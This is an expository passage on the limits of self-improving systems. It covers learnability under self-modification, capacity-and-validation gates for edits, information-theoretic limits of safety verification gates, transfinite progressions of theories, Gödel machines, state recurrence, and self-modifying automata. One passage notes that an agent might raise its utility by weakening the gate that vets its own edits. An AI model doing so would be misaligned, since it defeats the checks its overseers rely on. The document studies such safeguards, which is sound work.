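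Wang and colleagues apply this theorem to the *reachable family*, the union of all the model families that the agent could reach under its own rule for accepting edits. They conclude that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension. Suppose the agent starts with polynomials of degree 1 and raises the degree whenever this improves its fit. Its current family always has finite VC dimension, but if the degree can rise without limit, the reachable family has infinite VC dimension. Even putting the same cap on every family's VC dimension would not be enough, because a family with a single classifier has VC dimension 0, but infinitely many such families can together contain every possible classifier.

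The theorem is about worst cases, so an agent that crosses the boundary may still learn well. Wang and colleagues point out that modern neural networks often do much better than such bounds predict. Polynomials of unlimited degree also meet a weaker standard in learning theory, which allows the number of examples to depend on the classifier to be matched. To show that an agent would drive its VC dimension to infinity, Wang and colleagues assume that its utility function directly rewards larger families of classifiers and that a suitable enlargement is always available.

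### The two-gate rule

To keep an agent within the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose that it accept an edit only if the edit passes two tests:

- **Validation:** the error rate on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε_V + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new family lies inside a reference family, chosen before anyone looks at the validation set, with VC dimension at most K(m), where m is the number of training examples.

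Here τ is the improvement the designer demands. The margin ε_V is large enough that, with high probability, every model in the reference family has a validation error within ε_V of its true error. Suppose ε_V is 2 percentage points and τ is 1. An edit that lowers the validation error from 30% to 25% just passes. The old model's true error is at least 28% and the new model's is at most 27%, so true error has fallen by at least one point.

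Because the margin covers the whole reference family, the agent can reuse the same validation set for any number of edits. With high probability, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ, and the final model's error exceeds the lowest in its final family by at most a term of order √((K(m) + log(1/δ))/m), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The rule also limits how many times the agent can improve. An agent that starts with a true error of 30% can make at most 30 edits that each lower it by at least one percentage point.

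These guarantees assume that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution, that the validation set is independent of the training set, and that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. The agent must also choose a model from each family that fits the training data best or nearly best. An agent whose actions affect the data it later receives will usually violate the first assumption. If an agent changes several components at once, the capacity limit must cover every combination it could reach. The theorem covers the number of examples but not computing time.

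The gate must also stay fixed, or change only in ways that preserve the capacity limit. Otherwise, the agent might raise its utility by weakening the gate. Wang and colleagues recognise that guarding the gate with another gate starts a regress, and do not claim to have solved it.

### Errors over many rewrites

A gate with a small chance of error can still accept an unsafe rewrite if it judges enough of them. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk finite and still accept safe rewrites forever. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposal if that proposal is unsafe, and t_n the probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δ_n to be finite and the sum of the t_n to be infinite.

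He considers a gate that classifies proposals by a few measured features, where safe and unsafe proposals overlap. For such a gate,

t_n ≤ C × δ_n^β,

where C and β depend on how the features are distributed, and β is less than 1. Suppose δ_n shrinks like 1/n² and β is 2/3. Then t_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), and its sum is finite, so the gate eventually all but stops accepting safe changes. Scrivens proves the same for every schedule in which δ_n is at most c/n^p with p > 1, provided the overlap is strong enough for that p.

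The proof does not cover schedules that decrease more slowly. If δ_n is 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible classifier may meet both conditions. His result for a fixed number of proposals, N, applies to every schedule. If the δ_n add up to B, the sum of the t_n is largest when the gate spreads the risk evenly across the N proposals. The table assumes that B is 1 and that safe and unsafe proposals have bell-shaped distributions one standard deviation apart. It compares the best classifier with a gate that accepts half of all safe proposals and no unsafe ones.

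| Safe proposals | Expected acceptances, best classifier | Expected acceptances, error-free gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 500,000 |

The core theorems also assume that the distributions stay the same from one rewrite to the next and that the system's parameters vary continuously. The first assumption is doubtful for an improving system because a better program is likely to propose different changes.

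For the error-free gate, Scrivens starts from a program shown to be safe with a margin m in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing its parameters by a distance r alters its behaviour by at most L × r, then every change smaller than m/L is safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly those changes. It makes no errors if L is correct, but its guarantee doesn't cover other scenarios.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should rely on verification instead of classification, but the difference between the two gates comes from the information they use. The classifier uses features that safe and unsafe programs share, while the verifier uses all the parameters and a known region in which every program is safe. A classifier with the verifier's information could apply the same rule.

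In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Scrivens varied 147,456 added parameters and called a version safe if its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 versions sampled inside the accepted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. He estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five as a margin, so the absence of unsafe versions in the accepted region depends on that estimate.

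The error-free gate's acceptances in the table also don't necessarily amount to progress. Every version it accepts lies within m/L of the original program, so the system may be no farther from its starting point after half a million acceptances than after one. To move beyond that distance, it has to verify a new program as the centre of a new region.

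## Can a system grow stronger by adding its own axioms?

A gate that accepts only improvements it can prove will miss some, because its axioms are too weak to prove them all. An obvious remedy is to let the system add axioms as it runs. "Bounded" here refers to the set of theorems the system can prove. Adding an axiom it could already prove leaves that set unchanged, so growth has to come from axioms it can't prove, and something has to select them.

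### One step up

A sound theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. Since T is sound, Con(T) is true, so the theory T + Con(T) is also sound, and it proves more than T does. The new theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the system can add that consistency statement as a further axiom, and so on.

Adding Con(T) is safe only if T is sound. Let U be the earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory, Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Because U contains PA, it proves that U is inconsistent. Adding Con(U) therefore produces a contradiction, and a machine that always adds the statement that its own theory is consistent would turn U into a theory that proves everything.

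Adding reflection principles can strengthen a theory T more than adding Con(T). *Local reflection* adds "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, and Con(T) is the special case where φ is 0 = 1. *Uniform reflection* adds "for every n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)" for every formula φ(x). If one can show that T proves each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, uniform reflection gives "for every n, φ(n)", which T itself may be unable to prove. These axioms have ordinary mathematical content. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) points out that logicians can recast well-known fragments of arithmetic as reflection principles.

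### Past every finite stage

Repeating the step gives an endless series of theories, and the series can continue even after that.

| Stage | What the theory adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: T₀ is PA |
| 1 | "T₀ is consistent" |
| 2 | "T₁ is consistent" |
| … | … |
| ω | Nothing new: T_ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages |
| ω + 1 | "T_ω is consistent" |
| ω + 2 | "T_ω₊₁ is consistent" |
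| … | … |
| ω·2 | Nothing new: it combines the axioms of all the stages before it |

The stage numbers are *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. ω is the first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, …, and ω·2 is the first after ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, …. Much larger ones follow, such as ω² and ω^ω. Repeatedly stepping down from any ordinal to a smaller one reaches 0 after finitely many steps.

A machine needs a finite description of each stage. To state that T_ω is consistent, it must refer to T_ω through some program that lists its axioms. An *ordinal notation* is a number that encodes such a description. It denotes zero, the stage after one that another notation denotes, or the limit of an increasing sequence of notations that some program e outputs.

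Many programs have the limit ω. One outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, … and another outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, …, and both collect the same axioms. But PA may be unable to prove that two programs collect the same axioms, so "the theory that e describes is consistent" can be a much stronger statement for one program e than for another.

Some numbers look like notations but are bogus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* describes a program whose first output is the stage immediately after the program's own limit. Kleene's recursion theorem makes such a program possible. The theory at the limit then contains a theory that proves the limit theory consistent, so by Gödel's result both are inconsistent. Turing showed that no general method can separate genuine notations from bogus ones.

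### Turing's theorem and its catch

In 1939, Turing proved a result that seems to offer a way around incompleteness. For any true statement of the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where a computer can check each ψ(n), some notation for ω + 1 gives a theory that proves the statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it is true, a theory just past the finite stages proves it. Turing hoped that such a system would confine the non-mechanical part of these proofs to checking that notations are genuine.

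The catch is easiest to see in a version without ordinals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives. Let PA′ have all the axioms of PA, plus the axiom 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. A program can list these axioms while testing even numbers, adding 0 = 1 if a test fails. PA proves that if PA′ is consistent, Goldbach's conjecture is true, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. So PA plus "PA′ is consistent" proves the conjecture in a few lines.

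Nobody learns anything about primes from this. If the conjecture is true, PA′ has the same axioms as PA, which most mathematicians accept is consistent. But knowing that the axioms are the same requires already knowing that the conjecture is true.

Turing's proof hides the same trick in the notation for ω, the first stage at which there is a choice of program. His program, e, does the following on input n:

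1. Check ψ(0), ψ(1), …, ψ(n).
2. If all of them hold, output the usual notation for n. Otherwise, output the notation for the stage after e's own limit.

If the statement is true, e outputs 0, 1, 2, … and its limit is a genuine notation for ω. If the statement is false, e eventually refers to its own limit, and the limit theory is inconsistent. PA can prove all of this. The next stage has the axiom that the limit theory is consistent, so it proves the statement.

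A computer can construct e from the text of any statement of this form, true or false. For a false statement, the notation is bogus and the resulting theory proves everything. To use only genuine notations, a system would first have to determine which statements are true. No single notation works for every statement, either. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that such a notation would give a consistent, computably listable theory that proves every true statement of this form, which is impossible.

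### Feferman's extension to all of arithmetic

Turing also wanted to prove statements of the form "for every m there is an n", such as "for every m there is a pair of twin primes above m". Local reflection is too weak to prove all the true ones. Suppose that everything stage b proves follows from PA plus the true statements of Turing's simpler form. The next stage adds axioms of the form "if stage b proves φ, then φ". If stage b proves φ, then φ follows from PA plus those simpler truths, and so does the new axiom. If it doesn't, then "no proof of φ exists at stage b" is a true statement of the simpler form, and the new axiom follows from it. So everything provable at any stage follows from PA plus the simpler truths, which do not imply every true statement of the twin-prime form.

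The logician Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that uniform reflection goes further. For every true sentence of arithmetic, however complicated, there is a notation for an ordinal below ω^(ω^(ω+1)) at which the theory proves it.

Pakhomov and colleagues give simpler proofs. One of them turns a sentence φ into a computable ordering that has no infinite descent exactly when φ is true. Repeating uniform reflection along that ordering and one step beyond proves that induction along the ordering is valid, which implies φ. This method has the same limitation as Turing's, because knowing that the ordering has no infinite descent amounts to knowing φ.

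They also find how long the orderings must be. If φ begins with 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", an ordering of length ω^n + 1 is enough. For each n there is also a true sentence with 2n blocks for which no length up to ω^n is enough. Some true sentences of the twin-prime form therefore don't appear by stage ω under any ordering, but every true sentence of that form appears by stage ω + 1 under a suitable one. These results allow more orderings than the standard notations do. Pakhomov and colleagues regard such a bound as a negative result. If a suitable ordering makes every truth appear this early, the stage at which a sentence first appears can't measure how hard it is to prove.

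Fixing a single route through the notations, with one notation for each ordinal, might avoid the choice. Complete routes exist, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), they are so complicated that no program can follow them and even much more powerful kinds of definition can't describe them. Feferman and Clifford Spector found other routes that pass through every computable ordinal but still miss true sentences. *Progressions of theories*, a message to a logic mailing list, adds that this incompleteness doesn't depend on how the theories are defined, whereas the completeness theorems need contrived definitions of the axioms.

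In *Transfinite Progressions*, Franzén (2004) distinguishes this approach from a later one by Ulf Schmerl and Lev Beklemishev, which starts from one well-behaved ordering and builds the theories along it. A machine could follow the later approach, which has led to precise comparisons of the theories' strength. But when the ordering is fixed in advance, the theories no longer prove every truth.

### Stages that the system must justify

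A system could guard against bogus notations by moving to a new stage only after an earlier stage has proved that the new notation is genuine. Turing's shortcut to Goldbach's conjecture then fails, because the system would have to prove the conjecture before it could use the notation.

Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently worked out in the 1960s how far such a system can go. They considered theories about numbers and sets of numbers in which each definition of a set uses only sets already available. The limit is an ordinal called Γ₀, the Feferman–Schütte ordinal. It is far larger than ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but it still has a computable notation. The system can reach every stage below Γ₀, but none of those stages proves that a notation for Γ₀ really denotes an ordinal, so the system can't take the next step, though an outsider who accepts that all those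 stages are sound can.

The limit depends on the starting theory, but there always is one. If the system is sound, every notation it accepts describes an ordering with no infinite descent, and a program can list all these notations. Joining their orderings end to end and adding one more element gives a computable ordering that also has no infinite descent. This ordering is longer than every ordering on the list, so the system never accepts a notation for it.

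### Why every computable rule leaves gaps

The same limit applies to any program that adds axioms and never removes them. A second program could run the first and list everything that follows from the axioms so far, so the theorems of all stages together are computably listable. If they are all true, Gödel's theorem applies to the whole collection just as it applies to T₀, and some true sentences are not proved at any stage.

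Such a closed system does become stronger, because each stage proves something the previous one could not. But its initial program and axioms determine from the start every theorem it will ever prove.

John Myhill's *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964) is usually credited with a mechanical version of this growth, in which each machine builds a descendant that can prove more than its parent. The steps above give one way to build such a line of machines. Machine M₀ proves theorems from T₀. It also reads its own axioms and builds M₁, a machine of the same design that has those axioms plus one stating that they are consistent. M₁ builds M₂ in the same way.

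The parent can build a more powerful child because it can write down an axiom without proving it. But a single machine could simulate the whole line from the description of M₀ and prove everything that any descendant proves, so the line as a whole is as bounded as one machine. M₀ also cannot prove that M₁'s axioms are consistent, which is another form of the Löbian obstacle. If M₀ had to prove its child trustworthy before building it, the line could end with M₀.

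### What a Gödel machine may add

A Gödel machine works under that kind of restriction. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes Schmidhuber's paper, according to which the machine may replace its axioms only with "theorems derivable from the original axioms".

Adding derived axioms can still help, because storing a useful lemma that takes a long proof makes later proof techniques shorter. In the eight-instruction language used earlier, a technique that is five instructions shorter is 8⁵ (32,768) times as probable, so the searcher may find it that much sooner. The machine can then prove more within its lifetime, although the same theorems follow from its axioms. In an open machine, observations can add premises that the original axioms do not imply.

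To add Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, through an ordinary rewrite, the machine would have to prove in T that the rewrite is useful. That proof couldn't rely on Con(T) being true, because T can't prove Con(T).

### Adopting undecidable sentences

Hegelich and colleagues propose to drop this requirement. When a proof search fails, their system would find the intermediate claims on which the search stalled and adopt one of them, or its negation, as a new axiom.

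Suppose the system is trying to decide a sentence x, and its search shows that x is true exactly when b₁ and b₂ are both true, but it can't settle either one. If x is undecidable in T, then b₁ or b₂ must be undecidable too, since answers to both would decide x. If b₁ is undecidable, then T + b₁ and T + "not b₁" are both consistent, and each settles a question that T left open. The failed search is useful because it reveals what x depends on.

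But the system can't generally tell whether b₁ is undecidable or only needs a longer search. If T does prove b₁, then adding b₁ merely shortens later proofs, and adding its negation creates a contradiction. Hegelich and colleagues prove that no general procedure can distinguish these cases in advance, and that T can't certify the consistency of the extended theory.

Consistency would not identify the right extension anyway. Let T be PA and let b be "PA is consistent". Both PA + b and PA + "not b" meet the formal conditions that Hegelich and colleagues set for a new theory. Yet PA + "not b" is false, and in the earlier example a Gödel machine using it gave up a sure reward to search forever for a contradiction. With ten independent undecidable claims, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, consistent combinations of answers, and only one is entirely true.

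In their design, a selection operator removes candidates that fail its criteria but does not determine which of the rest the system adopts. They expect further inference, consistency checks, experience and the system's purposes to eliminate bad choices. None of these is guaranteed to rule out "PA is inconsistent", because a contradiction might still turn up after any number of failed searches. If a fixed program makes the final choice in a closed system and never withdraws an axiom, a program can again list all the system's theorems. Hegelich and colleagues accept a related limit on the information that any fixed architecture can add.

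There is a sensible way to choose among sentences of the form "for every n, ψ(n)", where ψ(n) can be checked for each n. If such a sentence is undecidable, it must be true, since a counterexample would refute it. Although the system can't identify all the undecidable sentences, it can adopt sentences of this form one by one and withdraw any that turn out to have a counterexample, along with everything it derived from them. It eventually withdraws every false sentence, so in the long run it holds exactly the true sentences of this form, a set that no program can list. This is possible only because the system can remove axioms.

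At any moment, however, some of the system's axioms may be false, and the system can't identify which. If it relies on a false axiom to justify an irreversible rewrite, withdrawing the axiom later won't undo the damage. The method also fails for the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, because no single number could refute either the claim or its negation.

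## Can a closed self-modifying system reach new states?

A closed system that adds axioms by a fixed rule can keep proving new theorems forever, although its starting program determines all of them. It can also keep reaching new states if it has unlimited memory, but with finite memory it eventually repeats itself. "Bounded" here refers only to the number of states the system reaches, whether or not they are useful.

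### Why finite memory leads to repetition

A memory of n bits has 2^n possible states. Suppose a closed, deterministic system keeps everything that varies in such a memory, including its modifiable program p. Its first 2^n + 1 states can't all be different, so it is in the same state at two times, i and j, with i < j. The next state depends only on the present one, so

s(i + 1) = F(s(i)) = F(s(j)) = s(j + 1).

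The same step gives s(i + 2) = s(j + 2), and so on. From time i onwards, the system repeats the same sequence of states every j − i steps. If it halts, it repeats a single state.

The proof holds no matter where the system stores its rule. If the program rewrites itself after time i, it must be back in its old form by time j, because the whole state is the same at both times. It then makes the same rewrites in every later cycle. The recurrence time, the number of steps before the trajectory begins to repeat, is therefore at most 2^n for both self-modifying and ordinary programs.

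The states before time i may never occur again. But if F is one-to-one, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state, then s(i) = s(j) implies s(i − 1) = s(j − 1), and so on back to s(0) = s(j − i). The system therefore returns to its starting state.

In practice, the limit may not matter. An 89-bit counter that advances a billion times per second takes almost 20 billion years to return to its start, which is longer than the age of the universe. A Gödel machine also keeps reaching new states even if its program does nothing, because its state includes a clock that advances every cycle. The machine doesn't repeat a state until the clock runs out of digits.

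A system that receives external input would not have to repeat the same cycle of states, because the same state could have different successors. It would still have at most 2^n states unless the input included more memory.

### A rule with its own memory

Suppose a system's data can take D values, and at each step a rule r turns the current value d into the next value, f(d, r). If the system computes the rule from the current data alone, so that r = g(d), then the next value is f(d, g(d)), which depends only on d. Each value therefore always has the same successor, and the data repeat within D steps.

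The toy machine, which moves a number up and down between 0 and 3, would behave differently under this design. If it subtracts 1 when d is 3 and adds 1 otherwise, the data run 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. The machine can never get back to 1, because it always adds 1 when d is 2.

The original toy machine stores its rule bit separately, so it can be at 2 with either rule. The pair (d, r) has D × R possible values, so the data can run for up to D × R steps before repeating. The toy machine uses six of its 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, and it would use all eight if it took one step at each end to flip r without changing d.

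| Design | Data, starting from 0 | Period of the data | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule computed from d | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, … | 2 | 4 |
| Toy machine | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, … | 6 | 8 |
| Toy machine with a separate step for each flip | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, … | 8 | 8 |

Extra memory doesn't always lengthen the data's cycle. If a machine counts 0, 1, 2, 3 over and over and flips an unused bit at the end of each round, the data and the bit together repeat every eight steps, but the data alone still repeat every four.

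Adding k bits of memory multiplies the limit on the number of states by 2^k, whether the bits store a rule or other data. The same counting applies to any finite cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change together in steps) whose rule depends on its state.

### New states from a fixed set

With unlimited memory, a closed system need not repeat. A counter that starts at 0 and adds 1 at each step has visited t + 1 states after t steps. Its set of visited states,

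V(t) = {s(0), s(1), …, s(t)},

grows forever. Its set of reachable states contains every state in the endless series s(0), F(s(0)), F(F(s(0))), …, and never changes. F and the starting state determine the whole series. If the counter adds 2 instead of 1, it will never reach 7, however long it runs. A state can therefore be new to V(t), but no state is ever new to the reachable set.

This is also true of a system that keeps rewriting its program. A machine could change its program from "print 0" to "print 1", then to "print 2", and so on. It would run infinitely many different programs, all of them determined by the first.

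The set of states a system can reach may be fixed but still unknown. If the system has finite memory, anyone with enough time can find the whole set by running the system until it repeats a state. If memory is unlimited, no general method can decide whether a system will reach a given state. Suppose every program erases its memory when it halts and writes a single mark that it never writes otherwise. A program then reaches the state with that mark only if it halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

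A closed system with unlimited memory must contain all of it from the start. A computer that is given another disk whenever it runs out of space receives hardware from outside, so it is not closed. If no disk is added, the limit of 2^n states applies.

### Ashby's argument and stored programs

Ashby defined a machine as "a set of states closed under a mapping" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine*). "Closed" here means only that the mapping never leads out of the set. Ashby's claim that no machine can change its own organisation follows easily from this definition.

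If a machine's own state determines when it switches between two mappings, f and g, then a single mapping h describes it throughout:

h(s) = f(s) in some states, and h(s) = g(s) in the others.

This h is the machine's real organisation, and it never changes.

Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes from the 1962 paper in which Ashby made this argument. Ashby accepted calling a system self-organising when its separate parts join up. But if the term meant changing from bad behaviour to good, he held that "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense." A machine S could appear to do so only when coupled to another machine, x, that changed it.

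Yet Ashby himself coined the term "self-organizing system" in his more hopeful 1947 paper, according to *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019). His 1947 and 1962 papers are compatible if the observer in the first leaves the switching variable out of the description, like someone who watches only the toy machine's d, and the observer in the second includes it. *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* goes further and treats self-organisation as a way of modelling systems instead of a class of systems. An ant colony, for example, isn't self-organising if we describe only its global behaviour.

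Ashby applied similar reasoning to the number of states. In a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, he measured organisation by redundancy, usually defined as 1 − H/H_max, where H is the entropy, or variety, of the system's behaviour in bits and H_max is the most that its number of states allows. A machine with eight states has an H_max of 3 bits. If it ends up alternating between two of them, H is 1 bit and redundancy is 2/3. Redundancy would also rise if H_max increased while H stayed the same, but Ashby did not count this as organisation because changing the number of states redefines the system. On this view, a system becomes more organised by using fewer of its existing states, and it cannot add new ones.

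A stored-program computer is a good test of the argument. Berrisford concludes from Ashby's work that changing a system requires a distinct, higher "meta system", but leaves open whether a Turing machine could change its own rules. A universal Turing machine's table is fixed, but no part of the program on its tape has to control the rest permanently. For example, the tape could hold two programs, A and B, where A rewrites B and hands over control, and B then rewrites A. Each program in turn acts as Ashby's x, and only F stays above both.

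The computer can also change from a bad way of behaving to a good one. For example, the chess program that works out endgames for itself could start with a crude rule and later overwrite it with the results. Ashby could reply that its complete organisation was always "use the crude rule until the results are ready, then use the results". This is correct by his definition, but by that definition no machine could count as changing itself, however much its behaviour improved.

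### Automata that create states

In *Self-Modifying Finite Automata*, Rubinstein and Shutt (1995) define machines that do seem to give themselves more states. They start from the ordinary *finite automaton*, which has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols from left to right. Each transition moves the automaton from one state to another when it reads a particular symbol. It accepts the string if it is in a final state when the string ends.

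A finite automaton can't check whether a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Given enough a's, it must reach the same state after two different counts, and from then on it can't distinguish them.

In a self-modifying finite automaton (SMFA), a transition can also add or delete other transitions, and the added ones may lead to newly created states. The automaton has a fixed number of registers, each counting the states it has created. In the simplest kind, a modification can refer only to the designer's original states and to the latest and next states from each register.

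An SMFA can solve the counting problem by building a chain of b-transitions as it reads the a's. This is how it might handle the string aaabbb, where B is one of its original states:

| What the automaton does | Transition it adds |
|---|---|
| Reads the first a | From B to new state 1, reading b |
| Reads the second a | From state 1 to new state 2, reading b |
| Reads the third a | From state 2 to new state 3, reading b |
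| Moves to B without reading anything | From state 3 to the final state, reading nothing |

It then follows the chain, reads three b's and accepts. With two b's it would stop partway along the chain, and with four it would reach the end with a symbol left over.

Rubinstein and Shutt allow an SMFA only finitely many kinds of modification, and a Turing machine must be able to compute the effect of each. They prove that SMFAs accept exactly the *recursively enumerable* languages, the same ones Turing machines accept. A language is a set of strings, and it is recursively enumerable if some program eventually accepts every string in the set and no others.

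Half of the proof is straightforward. At any moment, an SMFA has only finitely many transitions, so an ordinary program can store them and simulate the automaton.

The other half shows how an SMFA can imitate a Turing machine without deleting anything. It represents the tape as a path of transitions, one per square, that read no input. As the automaton follows the path, it builds a new path that represents the tape after one more step of the Turing machine. Each path is two squares longer than the one before, to leave room for the tape head to move either way. If the Turing machine halts, the automaton can reach its final state. The automaton may also follow an old path again, but this only creates a duplicate.

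The automaton reads its whole input before it starts to follow these paths. After that, nothing enters from outside, but the automaton can keep creating states forever.

The automaton has not used these states before, but its formal definition includes them from the start. The definition specifies a domain that contains the original states and every pair ⟨r, k⟩, where r is a register and k is a whole number. When the automaton creates its fifth state through register r, it begins to use the pair ⟨r, 5⟩.

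The extra power comes from the unlimited supply of numbers. If k could never exceed 1,000, the automaton would have finitely many possible states and transitions, and so finitely many ways to modify itself. An enormous but ordinary finite automaton could then do the same job.

Rubinstein and Shutt also consider automata with infinitely many kinds of modification. Such an automaton can accept any language, including those that no program can recognise. It has a separate modification for every string it might have read so far. Each one adds a transition to the final state for exactly those next symbols that would complete a string in the language. But the designer must put the correct answer for every string into the automaton before it starts, so self-modification adds nothing to what the designer supplied.

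### Kampis's component-systems

Rubinstein and Shutt defined the pairs ⟨r, k⟩ in advance, but a natural system might have no such list. The theorist George Kampis argues in *Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* that some systems create possibilities that no fixed description contains.

Kampis accepts that a program can never modify itself completely, because even one that changes its own interpreter and operating system leaves the processor unchanged. He attributes this limit to the separation of software from hardware, which he thinks need not exist in nature.

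His alternative is the *component-system*, which produces its own components. The main example is a network of large molecules that react with each other. He compares component-systems to Nomic, a game devised by Peter Suber in which players take turns proposing rule changes. The players vote on each change, and even the voting rules can change. They could turn the game into Monopoly by adopting rules for a board and dice and then repealing the original rules. In Nomic the players make the changes, whereas in a component-system the components act as the rules and produce new ones.

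Kampis finds a mechanism for this in a virus, φX174, whose genes overlap. The same stretch of DNA can produce different proteins depending on where the cell starts to read it, just as "nowhere" can be read as "now here". Other molecules control which reading occurs, so a new molecule can change what an old one does. This may produce more new molecules that change the readings again. Kampis calls these changes "shifting reading frames". A Turing machine, by contrast, always reads its tape the same way.

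The obvious reply is that a larger description could include the new states from the start. It would list every molecule that could exist, so that each new one is a move within that larger space. If the system can also change how it reads its molecules, the description would include every way of reading them, or reading frame. Kampis anticipates this reply and answers that any fixed set of reading frames can be extended by adding one more, so a computer has a bounded set while a self-modifying system has an unbounded one.

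This answer shows only that no *finite* list is enough. Any finite list of whole numbers can also be extended, yet the counter's short rule produces every whole number. A computer could likewise generate reading frames without limit, as an SMFA generates states. To put component-systems beyond computation, Kampis would have to show that no computable rule generates their reading frames. He asks the reader to agree that the context is "never finitely definable", but this is the point in dispute. *Towards Autopoietic Computing* (2010) describes the claim that component-systems are uncomputable as controversial.

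Kampis also cites the chemist Otto Rössler's idea of a "privileged zero", which holds that a chemical a system has not yet produced is absent from the system, rather than present in an amount of zero. But this can be a difference in notation. One model may list every possible molecule and set nearly all the amounts to zero, while another adds each molecule when it first appears. If both use the same reaction laws, they predict the same sequence of molecules.

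A review of Kampis's 1991 book, *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*, offers a more practical argument. According to the review, Kampis argues that describing a component takes about as much information as producing it, so a model offers no shortcut and one has to run the system to find out what it does. The reviewer agrees with his conclusion but thinks he should concede that a larger description is possible in principle and argue instead that it would be useless. For example, the DNA of φX174 is about 5,400 letters long, and the number of possible DNA strings of that length has more than 3,200 digits. A system could visit only a tiny fraction of them, and scientists could not check which ones do something interesting.

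Kampis also argues, correctly, that nobody can list in advance all the *properties* that new combinations will have. If each property picks out a set of states, then a system with eight states has 2^8, or 256, possible properties. For a system with infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that even an infinite list would leave out some properties. But this is also true of the simple counter, whose states we can easily list, so an incomplete list of properties doesn't show that any state is missing from a list of states.

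Even if real component-systems escaped every fixed description, that would not settle the question for closed systems. A virus reproduces only inside a cell, which supplies materials and energy, and the cell depends on its own surroundings. Kampis himself writes that evolution "needs an open universe".

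## What happens when a cellular automaton's rule depends on its state?

Kampis's claim that evolution needs an open universe is hard to test on molecules. Cellular automata are simpler, and a computer can run hundreds of thousands of them. The experiments below measure boundedness by how long a system runs before its states, or the rules it uses, begin to repeat.

### Elementary cellular automata

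An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number. Rule 30, for example, is 00011110:

| Pattern | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
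|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the ends of the row join to form a ring, Rule 30 turns 00100 into 01110. The middle cell has the pattern 010 and stays 1. Its two neighbours have the patterns 001 and 100 and become 1, while the outer cells have 000 and stay 0. A ring of w cells has 2^w possible rows, so under a fixed rule the rows begin to repeat within 2^w steps.

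### Computing the rule from the row

In *Self-referencing cellular automata* (2014), Pavlic, Adams and colleagues let the current row of cells determine the rule. Their main example has 24 cells, divided into eight blocks of three. Each block supplies one bit of the rule, which is 1 if the block's outer two cells differ and 0 if they match. The automaton applies the resulting rule for one step, and the new row then determines the next rule.

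Each of the 256 rules is selected by 65,536 of the 16.8 million possible rows. Rule 204 leaves every row unchanged, so all 65,536 rows that select it are fixed points. Rule 51 flips every cell. Flipping both outer cells of a block doesn't change whether they match, so the flipped row also selects Rule 51, and the automaton alternates between the two rows forever. In one less simple run, the rule stops changing at step 14 and the row at step 16. In another, the row and the rule both keep cycling.

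Because this automaton stores only its row, it has the same limit of 2^w steps as one with a fixed rule. Pavlic and colleagues suggest that future versions could also use earlier rows to determine the rule, which would require more memory.

### An organism and its environment

Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, divide a system into two parts, which they call the "organism" and the "environment". The organism is a ring of w cells whose rule can change. They define two properties:

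- **Unbounded evolution:** the organism's sequence of rows, or its sequence of rules, takes more than 2^w steps to repeat. This is the longest that an isolated ring of the same width could take under a fixed rule.
- **Innovation:** no isolated ring of the same width produces the organism's sequence of rows under any fixed rule.

They call a system open-ended only if it has both properties.

The paper's example uses six states and two rules, α and β. Starting from state 3, α alone leads to two states and β alone to one. If something outside switches between the rules, the states can run 3, 5, 6, 4, 1, 5, 6, 4, 1. This sequence is innovative because neither rule produces it alone, but it is not unbounded because it starts repeating after five states, within the limit of six. A different series of switches gives a recurrence time of 13, so that evolution is both innovative and unbounded.

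The five-state sequence shows that innovation depends on which fixed rules are allowed. Each state in that sequence always has the same successor, so a third fixed rule could produce all of it. But no fixed rule on six states could produce the sequence that has a recurrence time of 13.

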